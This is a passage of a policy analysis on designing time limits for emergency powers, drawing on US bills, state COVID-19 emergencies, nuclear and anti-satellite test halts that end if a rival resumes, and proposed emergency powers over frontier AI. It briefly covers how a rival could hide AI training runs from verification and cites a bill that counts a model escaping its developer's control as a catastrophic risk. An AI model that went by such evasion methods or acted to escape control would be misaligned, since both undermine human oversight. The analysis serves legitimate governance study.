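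The period must also be long enough for the legislature to act. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a committee can hold a resolution of approval for ten calendar days. The Senate can then take it up immediately and debate it for up to 14 hours, while the House must wait until the third legislative day after the committee stage. If a member introduces the resolution on the day of the declaration, both chambers can vote within about two and a half weeks. If members wait until after the twentieth day to introduce it, a hostile committee can hold it until the emergency ends.

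H.R. 3908 counts 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House. Members would get a month or more of working time, but an emergency declared at the start of the August recess could last well into the fall without a vote. Counting working days also gives the chambers some control over the clock. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end Trump's first tariff emergencies. The rule changed only the House's own timetable for a vote. Neither chamber alone could extend the 30 calendar days in the ARTICLE ONE Act, because that limit would be part of the law on how long the emergency lasts.

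The House protected the COVID-19 emergency by suspending the timetable for ending it, but under a default-to-stop rule, suspending the timetable for approving an emergency would cause it to end.

The ARTICLE ONE Act lets congressional leaders recall members when Congress isn't in session. If an attack or other emergency makes it physically impossible for Congress to convene, the 30 days start only when it convenes. This exception is sensible, but it allows the longest period of unchecked power in the disasters that would make oversight hardest.

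Kentucky's legislature meets for only part of the year, and only the governor can call a special session. After the state's supreme court let the legislature's 30-day limit take effect in August 2021, Governor Andy Beshear had to call a special session to extend the COVID-19 emergency. Legislators extended it until January 2022 but ended the statewide mask requirement in schools. The limit therefore changed policy as well as procedure, because Beshear needed an extension from a legislature whose majority disagreed with him.

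### How often the legislature votes again

Short renewal periods give opponents more chances to win changes, but each vote takes time and bargaining. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen compares the effort that permanent and temporary laws require. A permanent law takes a lot of work to pass, then less work to defend against repeal. A temporary law is usually easier to pass because opponents know it will end, but its supporters have to pass it again to keep it in force.

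Leave aside the cost of defending a law between votes. Suppose a permanent law costs *P* to pass, and a temporary one costs *T* at first and *R* to renew after *k* years. If legislators value a cost one year away at a fraction *d* of the same cost today, the temporary law is cheaper when

*T* + *d*<sup>*k*</sup>*R* < *P*.

Suppose a permanent law takes 100 units of effort to pass, a temporary law takes 70 each time, and *d* = 0.9. With a three-year term, the temporary law takes 70 + 51 = 121, more than the permanent one. With a ten-year term, it takes 70 + 24 = 94, slightly less. These invented numbers illustrate why Gersen expects short-lived laws to take more effort to pass and renew. He also expects less effort between votes, since opponents have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year of a law that ends after the third. He finds no general answer about which kind of law takes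 more effort overall.

If opponents of an emergency power wait for its deadline to challenge it, the executive may face less resistance in the meantime. Gersen expects people to treat a law with a long renewal period as permanent until the deadline approaches. A yearly vote on an emergency is frequent enough to avoid that, though a year is a long time for a technology that changes within months.

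The two American bills make an emergency's end unusually disruptive. Contracts the government signed under the emergency power would terminate, and the government would have to return unspent money it had moved from other programs. The ARTICLE ONE Act has a savings clause, but it covers only court cases, penalties and rights that already exist, so it would not keep a program going. An AI project that rented computing capacity under such a power could not make its suppliers a firm commitment beyond the next vote. Suppliers would probably charge more for that risk, or prefer other customers.

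The ARTICLE ONE Act requires a president to name each statute the emergency will activate, and it lets Congress approve the emergency while rejecting some of those powers. Members can propose amendments only to remove a power from the list or restore one that the president had named. A member who supports an emergency but objects to one power can therefore try to remove that power without opposing the whole emergency. The two chambers could still approve different lists and run out of time to reconcile them, as they did with section 215, but the bill gives them much less to disagree about.

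### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter rule, which he called a "supermajoritarian escalator", in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004). After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next extension, for two months, would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

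Ackerman argues that majorities are unreliable in a panic. Few legislators want to vote against emergency measures after an attack, and the government's party can usually renew them afterward. A rising threshold lets progressively smaller minorities block renewal as the shock recedes. Officials also know from the first day that they will soon need their opponents' support, which may discourage them from abusing the power.

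Here is how the rule would work in a chamber of 100 members who all vote, if support fell by eight votes each time:

| Time since the declaration | Votes needed | Opponents who could end it | Votes in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 week** | 51 | 50 | 92 | Continues |
| **About 2 months** | 60 | 41 | 84 | Continues |
| **About 4 months** | 70 | 31 | 76 | Continues |
| **About 6 months** | 80 | 21 | 68 | Ends |

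The emergency ends after about six months even though 68 members want to keep it. An emergency with a steady 65 supporters would end after about four months, when the threshold reached 70. Under a simple majority rule, both would continue.

One objection is that, even if the danger were real, twenty-one members could end an emergency that everyone else considered necessary, or threaten to end it unless they got something unrelated in return. An enemy would need to persuade or outlast only that minority. Ackerman's answer is that he designed the escalator for terrorist attacks, after which a government has to prevent a second strike and reassure the public, rather than for wars that threaten a country's survival. If a problem lasts for years, the legislature can pass ordinary laws to deal with it.

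That answer is fairly convincing for mass detention, which was Ackerman's main example, but much less convincing for a long technical project. A government AI project might take years to produce results and would face the 80 percent threshold within months, whatever its merits. If the emergency power were a ban on dangerous training, the same 21 members could lift it.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version. The first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority of the National Assembly's 400 members, or 201, and later ones need 240. From the second extension on, 161 members can end an emergency by voting no or staying away. Congress could set rising thresholds by statute, but they would be less secure than South Africa's because a later Congress could remove them with another statute.

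Strict rules can also lead governments to choose a different law. South Africa responded to COVID-19 by declaring a "state of disaster" under a separate act, rather than a state of emergency. The act let a minister extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted just over two years. The British government likewise relied on older public health powers and a new Coronavirus Act during the pandemic instead of using the Civil Contingencies Act.

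### Declaring the same emergency again

An end date may not limit an emergency if the executive can declare the same one again after it lapses. Wisconsin limits a governor's emergency to 60 days unless the legislature extends it. During the pandemic, Governor Tony Evers repeatedly declared new emergencies without a legislative extension. The legislature voted to end one of them on February 4, 2021, and Evers declared another the same day, partly because the state stood to lose nearly $50 million a month in federal food aid without an emergency in effect. On March 31, the state's supreme court ruled 4 to 3 that he had exceeded the limit.

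The American bills try to stop presidents from declaring the same emergency again. If Congress doesn't approve an emergency, the ARTICLE ONE Act bars the president from declaring one over "the same circumstances" for the rest of that term. A president could read that phrase narrowly and claim that a new event had changed the circumstances. H.R. 3908 refers to "substantially the same circumstances", which would be harder to evade. It also bars a new declaration on those grounds once an emergency has reached its five-year limit.

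A strict bar on declaring the same emergency again causes problems when a threat returns or gets worse. Suppose Congress lets an AI emergency lapse because a rival has stopped its own work, and the rival resumes six months later. The president could declare a new emergency and argue that circumstances had changed, but companies that received orders under it could sue, and nobody would know for some time whether the orders were valid. Pennsylvania and Kentucky have a more flexible rule that lets their governors declare a similar emergency again, but only if the legislature approves it first.

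Pennsylvania adopted that solution after facing a state version of the *Chadha* problem. In June 2020 its legislature voted to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled that the resolution had to go to Governor Tom Wolf, who could veto it. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution to impose the 21-day limit and to let the legislature end an emergency by simple majority without the governor. Congress cannot give itself that power by statute, because the *Chadha* ruling rests on the federal Constitution, but it can copy the time limit and the bar on new declarations.

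### Whether deadlines make legislatures reconsider

The hope that a deadline will force a legislature to reconsider dates from the founding of the United States. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in the *Federalist Papers* that this would oblige Congress to debate the need for an army and vote "in the face of their constituents". In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry defended an end date for a tax on imports because the president or a single chamber could otherwise block repeal. Gersen, who recounts both arguments, is not convinced that Hamilton was right, because a temporary law may be easier to pass and legislators may examine it less carefully when they renew it.

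Legislatures sometimes renew emergency powers as a matter of routine. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament now has to renew it every year. *Permanent Emergency*, an article on the design of emergency constitutions, finds that renewal there has become "routine rather than exceptional". One reason is that other Israeli laws remain valid only while an emergency is in force, so a lapse would disrupt matters unrelated to any current threat. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, passed within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, also needed regular renewal. Parliament kept it or a successor in force for more than 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law. The Coronavirus Act required a vote in the House of Commons every six months. Members renewed it by 330 to 24 the first time, by 484 to 76 the second, and without a recorded vote the third.

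France's emergency was less routine, but it ended in much the same way. Parliament extended it six times. The third extension, in May 2016, dropped the police power to search homes without a judge's approval. On July 14, President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening an attacker drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency for another six months and restored the searches. The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, when a new law put weaker versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Parliament also gave the most contested of these an end date, then made them permanent in 2021.

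Other renewals bring real changes, as those of section 215 did in 2006 and 2015. Gersen's main case study is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which committed the federal government to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Insurers had begun to exclude terrorism from their policies after September 11, 2001, and Congress responded in November 2002 with a three-year program. Gersen argues that the market had largely recovered by then, but Congress still renewed the program in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. Two of these renewals made insurers bear more of the losses, and the other two left their share about the same. The deadlines improved the program but did not end it.

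Measures that need renewal do sometimes lapse. A federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. Congress renewed the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, several times before letting it expire in 1999. By then, such investigations had hurt presidents of both parties, and neither party had much reason to keep the law. In Pennsylvania, Governor Wolf had been renewing an emergency over opioid addiction since January 2018. Soon after renewal became the legislature's decision, legislative leaders declined to extend the emergency, and it ended in August 2021.

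We cannot estimate a renewal rate from these cases, because they are the ones people remember. A proper estimate would need a full list of temporary powers and what happened at each deadline. Even that could mislead, since legislatures may put end dates on the powers they are least sure about. Gersen concludes on theoretical grounds that a temporary law can be more or less likely to last than a permanent one, depending on how much easier it was to pass and how hard it is to renew.

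Gersen is more confident that temporary laws help legislators make better-informed decisions. If legislators decide in stages, they can learn from the first period, and a fear that distorted the first vote may have faded by the second. This is most valuable when the first decision is likely to be wrong, but if it is likely to be right, the extra votes mainly add risk. He therefore favors temporary laws for newly recognized dangers.

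Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing in *Lasting legislation* that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they damage the political process. Gersen himself acknowledges one way they can do this, by giving legislators another chance at each deadline to extract support from the groups that depend on renewal. A company waiting for Congress to renew or drop a ban on AI training would be an obvious target.

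From 1976, about half the states passed laws setting deadlines by which agencies would close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. Gersen reports that the laws soon fell out of favor because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the early reviews probably did some good by closing low-value agencies, but that the surviving agencies then learned how to pass. In a more positive study for the Mercatus Center, which generally favors less regulation, the economists Brian Baugus and Feler Bose argue that a deadline makes a legislature's threat to overrule an agency credible. If so, agencies may change their behavior before a review, and a count of closures would miss the effect.

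Research on security powers is more relevant here. Emily Berman, in "The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions" (2013), found that the deadlines Congress set after September 11 produced much less serious review than their supporters promised. She wrote just before the Snowden disclosures, so her findings don't cover the 2015 reform of section 215.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are more skeptical of legal limits in general. *The Executive Unbound* (2011) argues that statutes such as the National Emergencies Act and the War Powers Resolution have done little to constrain presidents, who answer mainly to voters and public opinion. The National Emergencies Act is a default-to-continue law, so its record is little evidence about default-to-stop rules. The War Powers Resolution supports their view better, because presidents have repeatedly found ways around its 60-day limit. But the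 Pennsylvania and Kentucky cases are evidence against the strongest version of that view. In both states, a governor lost a power or had to accept changes because a deadline arrived and the legislature had different priorities.

In Kentucky and Pennsylvania, the governor's opponents controlled the legislature, and the public could see what the orders did. A government AI project might satisfy neither condition, because the president's party may control Congress and most of the work would be secret. The American bills address secrecy by requiring regular reports to Congress, every six months under the ARTICLE ONE Act and every three months under H.R. 3908. For an AI project, those reports would have to describe what the models can do and how the government uses them. Otherwise, members would vote on the project knowing as little about it as most of them knew about section 215 before 2013.

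## Halts that end if a rival resumes

A rival-conditional halt is a ban that ends by law if a rival does the banned thing. No vote is needed to continue the ban or to end it once the rival acts. Congress has sometimes used this condition instead of a renewal deadline, which arrives on schedule whatever a rival is doing. Most American experience with rival-conditional halts comes from weapons testing.

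### The nuclear test ban of 1992

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in October 1990 and France in April 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). That August the U.S. Senate voted 68 to 26 for an amendment by Senators Mark Hatfield, Jim Exon and George Mitchell to end American tests too. A version of the amendment became section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (1992), a large spending bill.

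The section banned all underground tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 tests, mostly of new safety features, if the president reported the plans to Congress and Congress did not pass a joint resolution against them within 90 days. After September 30, 1996, the United States could not test underground "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

President George H. W. Bush signed the bill, which also funded a particle collider he supported, but called the testing section "highly objectionable". In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), he complained that future American testing would depend on another country's actions rather than on American security needs.

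The final clause is one sentence long. It doesn't define a nuclear test, name anyone to decide whether one has taken place, or provide for restoring the ban if the foreign state stops again. A test by any foreign state, even an ally, ends the ban. Other versions in 1992 were narrower. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* describes the Senate amendment as ending the ban only after a test by the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics. A House proposal, which appears in the League's *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992), required the president to certify that a former Soviet republic had tested.

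### China's test in 1993

President Bill Clinton set a similar condition before the final ban took effect. In a July 1993 address, he extended the halt until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests" (White House, 1993). If another nation did test, he said he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them.

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993), dated September 17, warned that China was preparing a nuclear test for October 5 and urged Clinton to reinforce his commitment to the halt. China tested almost exactly on that date. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993) announced that Clinton had told the department to get ready to test the following year.

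Clinton went no further. The South China Morning Post reported that 24 senators from both parties urged him not to resume testing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton Should Avoid New Nuclear Tests* noted that this was China's 38th test, while the United States had conducted 942, according to the figures then public. The condition for the halt had failed within three months, but Clinton had promised only to prepare and to ask Congress, so he could keep the halt without openly abandoning his policy.

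### What happened after the ban lifted

India tested on May 11, 1998, about nineteen months after the final ban began. On a plain reading of the clause, the ban ended that day. Pakistan tested later that month, and North Korea has tested six times, most recently in 2017, but the United States has not tested since 1992.

Clinton instead answered India and Pakistan with sanctions under the Glenn Amendment, a 1977 law that cuts off aid to certain countries that set off a nuclear device. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) dates the sanctions on India to two days after its first test. Congress soon found them too broad, and by mid-July it had exempted financing for food and farm exports for a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*.

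Since 1998 the American halt has rested on presidential policy, though the clause still appears in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, where a reader could mistake it for a ban in force. The United States has also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, and signatories are not supposed to undermine a treaty's purpose. But the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

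India's test also meant that supporters of testing no longer needed a new law to remove the ban. Instead, opponents needed one to restore it, and a president who wanted to test could veto the bill.

Presidents kept the halt because resuming would have gained the United States little. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains that the country had conducted 1,054 tests by its own count, and that its laboratories could check the weapons with computer models and experiments that produce no nuclear yield. Rusten (2026) notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical or military need to test. New U.S. tests would also have encouraged less experienced states to test and catch up. Experts raised this danger again in Losey's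 *Experts* (2025) after President Donald Trump called for testing in October 2025.

So the Indian and Pakistani tests allowed the United States to test but gave it little reason to. Both countries had small arsenals, and a few more American tests would not have made either less of a threat. The decision might have been different if Russia had conducted a series of tests, so the episode is weak evidence of how a president would react to testing by a close rival.

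The clause also allowed testing to resume only in response to a rival's conduct. In June 1996 Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed an amendment letting the president resume testing if a weapon developed a serious fault before the treaty took effect. The Clinton administration objected that this would disrupt the treaty talks. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996), it added that preparing a test would take a year or more, long enough to ask Congress to change the law. The amendment did not become law.

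### The anti-satellite ban of 1985

In the early 1980s the U.S. Air Force was developing a missile that a fighter jet would fire at satellites in low orbit. The Soviet Union already had a cruder weapon, which maneuvered near its target and exploded. In 1983 the Soviet government announced that it would not be the first to put such weapons in space as long as other countries held back.

At first Congress only required the president to certify certain facts before an anti-satellite weapon was tested against an object in space, including that the United States was negotiating in good faith to limit such weapons. President Ronald Reagan made the certification on August 20, 1985, according to the White House (1985). On September 13 the missile being tested destroyed an aging American research satellite.

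That December Congress went further and barred additional tests against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted a new test. Peace Magazine reported that the Pentagon planned to aim the missile at the heat of a star, which the law did not cover. The Air Force ran two such tests in 1986, although they could not show that the missile would hit a satellite.

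Each side's halt now depended on the other's. In April 1986 Moscow said it would end its own halt if the United States tested against a target in space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*. Reagan asked Congress to lift the ban. His administration argued, in a paper now on the Federation of American Scientists' website, that the Soviets could stop testing at little disadvantage because their weapon already worked. This was a fair point, because a halt sets back a side less when it has finished its tests, a position the United States would later hold in nuclear testing.

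The Soviet Union did not test again, so no president made the certification. Congress kept the restriction in later laws, and the Reagan administration canceled the missile in 1988. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) partly credits the congressional limits and the Soviet halt with slowing the deployment of such weapons. This is the best American example of a lasting halt that would have ended if a rival resumed, although the missile was also far over budget and might have been canceled anyway.

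In August 1985, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and asked Reagan to do the same. Reagan refused and kept testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times and threatened to end it, but the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The first long halt in nuclear testing was not based on any law. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union stopped as well. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested on November 1 and November 3. Eisenhower announced that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped testing.

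At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the American pledge not to test nuclear weapons expire. He declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had joined neither pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing the French tests among its reasons. It began two days later and carried out dozens of tests over the next ten weeks or so, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had clearly prepared them while the halt was still in effect. The United States managed an underground test on September 15 but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

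President John F. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again accept a halt without inspections. He also doubted that the country could simply stay prepared, saying in a March 1962 speech that a free society "cannot keep top-flight scientists concentrating" on an experiment that may never happen.

The U.S. government tried to stay ready to resume nuclear testing. When the Senate considered the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, the military asked for several safeguards in return for its support. These included strong weapons laboratories, better detection of foreign tests and the ability to resume atmospheric testing quickly. Thirty years later, Congress gave up the last of these. *50 USC 2531* forbids spending to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere, but it set aside $211 million in fiscal year 1994 to maintain the Nevada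 test site and the ability to resume underground tests.

Since 1993 the official goal has been readiness to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. The Congressional Research Service reports that safety and environmental rules account for more of this delay than equipment does, and that a president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency. The current cost of readiness is hard to identify because the government has had no separate budget for it since fiscal year 2010 and pays for it through wider research programs that also keep existing weapons reliable.

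### Who decides that a rival has resumed

The American halts answered this question in different ways:

| Halt | Whose tests counted | Who judged | What a rival's test would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eisenhower's 1958 offer** | The Soviet Union's | The president | Free the United States to test |
| **1985 anti-satellite ban** | The Soviet Union's | The president, who had to certify it to Congress | Lift the ban |
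| **Clinton's 1993 policy** | Any nation's | The president | Start preparations and a request to Congress |
| **1992 law, from October 1996** | Any foreign state's | Nobody named | Lift the ban |

None of these halts required the United States to resume testing. Each left that decision for the president to make later, and in both 1958 and 1998 the president was free to test but chose not to.

India and Pakistan announced their 1998 tests, so nobody needed to judge the evidence. A more recent case is much harder to judge. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. They pointed to a magnitude 2.75 event that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded. China called the accusation "outright lies", according to Rusten.

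The CTBTO, which monitors compliance with the test-ban treaty, could not determine whether China had conducted a nuclear test. Its sensors had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart, it said in a statement on February 17 (CTBTO 2026). But the network can reliably identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and both events were far smaller. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, places both events well over 100 kilometers from China's test site. International inspectors could visit only after the treaty enters into force, which requires both China and the United States to ratify it.

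American officials say that China hid the test by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. In September 2026 the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect such tests, according to NNSA (2026). Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that by October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

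If the 1992 ban had still been in force, the United States could have claimed that the ban ended with the alleged test in June 2020, almost six years before the public heard of that test. The clause does not specify whether such a claim would need proof. As with the 60-day limit on combat, courts would probably have left the question to the president.

The two countries might not agree on what counts as a test. American officials read the treaty as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies finding that Russia and China may consider some very small nuclear experiments acceptable.

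When several governments make their halts depend on each other, one false accusation that a country has resumed can also end all the halts. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Russian president Vladimir Putin said Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

### Could anyone tell that a rival had resumed training?

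A similar clause for AI might ban training runs above a certain amount of computing unless a rival carried out such a run. Its drafters would have to decide whether a foreign company counts as a rival, since the 1992 clause mentions only a "foreign state". A training run would also be much harder to detect than a nuclear test.

A training run is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, which releases its energy in an instant and sends shock waves through the earth. Training takes weeks or months inside a building full of computer chips. Satellites can spot a large data center, and its power lines and cooling equipment give a rough idea of its size, but none of this reveals what the chips are computing. The same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Modern training makes these two uses harder to tell apart, because a model often learns by generating huge numbers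 of answers and getting scored on them, and it also generates answers when serving customers.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten proposed ways to check whether a rival has resumed. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others need inspectors inside data centers and chip factories, or chips that report their own location or use.

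*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a detailed cooperative scheme for checking developers' training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of its training runs. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the log. A developer that hid a large run would have to use thousands of chips for a long time, so even a modest sample would probably catch it. The scheme fails if the developer has a large stock of chips the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit also wants inspectors to track chips from the factory onward.

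In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and interviews or whistleblower programs for staff. If one layer failed, another might still catch a violation. They were optimistic that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work, but much of the technology still had to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat.

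The strongest of these methods need the rival's consent. They could support a treaty, but a country that halted alone would have to rely on satellites, spies and leaks, a position much like that of test-ban monitors who cannot send inspectors. A rival could also hide a run, much as decoupling hides a nuclear test, by splitting it among several ordinary-looking data centers, though moving data between them would slow the run.

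A fixed limit on computing would also become less useful over time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after the limit was set, a run just under it would reach a level of performance that had originally required eight times as much computing.

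The evidence that a rival has resumed will often be unclear, so the law would need to say what happens when there is doubt. If the halt ends only when the president certifies that a rival has trained a model above the limit, it stays in place when the rival hides a training run well. If the halt continues only while the rival lets inspectors in, it ends when evidence is missing, and the rival can release both sides by refusing inspections. The second rule gives a rival that wants the halt to last a reason to accept inspections, but it makes sense only if there are inspections to accept, and most of those needed did not exist in 2025.

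Readiness to resume would also differ. A nuclear test site has few other uses, but a company that stops training can use its chips to run existing models and earn money from them. It could then resume training in days or weeks, if it still had the staff. Kennedy's worry about scientists also applies, since good researchers may leave a company or country where they can't do the work.

A quick restart leaves little time to check whether the rival has really resumed. In 1996 the White House counted on a year or more of preparation to get any new law it needed, and that delay would also have given it time to check a doubtful report of a foreign test. AI developers might have finished a good part of a new training run before anyone discovered that the report was wrong. A training halt that ends if a rival resumes would therefore need a waiting period written into the law. The safe length of that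 period depends on the size of the lead over the rival.

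## Emergency powers over frontier AI in current law and bills

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let the models return on July 1, and needed no vote of Congress for either decision. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice. Members of Congress later made several proposals to put such powers into law, but none had passed by early December.

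### What the executive can already do

Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, whether or not the technology is dangerous to Americans. But a company that offers a model to anyone online may not be able to tell foreign users from American ones, so a limit on foreign access can force it to withdraw the model entirely. The main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no end date, so the 19-day halt worked much like a default-to-continue power. If the department had done nothing more, the models would presumably have stayed off the market, and Congress could have ended the halt only by passing a law that the president could veto.

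In early June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Lawfare, companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The order lasts until a president revokes it, but revoking it would not legally stop or start any AI work because companies take part by choice.

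After June 12, however, a company had to consider what might happen if it refused. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Outsiders have trouble judging how voluntary the reviews are because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

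A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The legal basis for this deadline is unclear. Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits, so the SI Force would need some other authority to punish a company that ignored the deadline. It may be counting on companies to comply because they fear another export-control order or want to stay on good terms with the administration.

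### The Defense Production Act and a government project

All these powers restrain private companies, which train the most capable American models. The U.S. government runs no publicly known frontier AI project.

In an emergency involving frontier AI, the U.S. government would probably turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president direct scarce materials, services and facilities toward national defense and make companies fill defense orders before others. A president could try to use these powers to obtain chips or data-center capacity. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Donald Trump revoked the order behind the requirement in January 2025.

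Most of the Defense Production Act follows a default-to-stop rule. In 2018 Congress set September 30, 2025, as the end date for its main powers, so a president could use them in late 2026 only if a later extension was still in force. A few parts are permanent, including the government's authority to review foreign investments. A savings clause also preserves contracts and other obligations that the government entered into before a lapse. After a lapse, an AI project could therefore keep the computing capacity it had already ordered, but it could not force companies to supply more. Companies that train models for themselves could carry on as before.

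A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal raises the possibility of government ownership of advanced AI. It would create an Energy Department program to test advanced AI systems and give Congress the evidence it needs for oversight (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The department would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for regulating these systems. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that the options for study include nationalization. The plan would be a recommendation to Congress and would not authorize a government project.

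### How a FRONTIER Act order would start and end

Among the proposals to restrain private companies, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed time limits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached", and most of the bill concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports.

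Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

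The bill sets figures for the size of the harm but not for its probability, which only has to be "foreseeable and material". It defines "imminent" as "present or impending", so the secretary would have considerable discretion.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1:

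| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| **March 1** | The provisional order takes effect |
| **March 11** | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| **April 10** | Last day for the secretary to rule, if the company waited until March 11 |
| **April 14** | The secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one lapses |
| **July 13** | The final order lapses unless the secretary has renewed it |

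The provisional order can end earlier. If the company requests a hearing immediately and the secretary rules on March 15, the order lapses a week later, on March 22, unless a final order has replaced it.

A secretary who missed these dates could lose the power to halt the model. The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and only after ruling on any request for a hearing. If the provisional order lapses first, the secretary can issue another one only on "materially different" facts. The company could then resume work even if the danger remained unchanged.

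The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Every renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Three renewals would be enough to halt a model for more than a year. The secretary must lift the order early if the company meets the conditions written into it, or if the work would no longer be an imminent danger. A company can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

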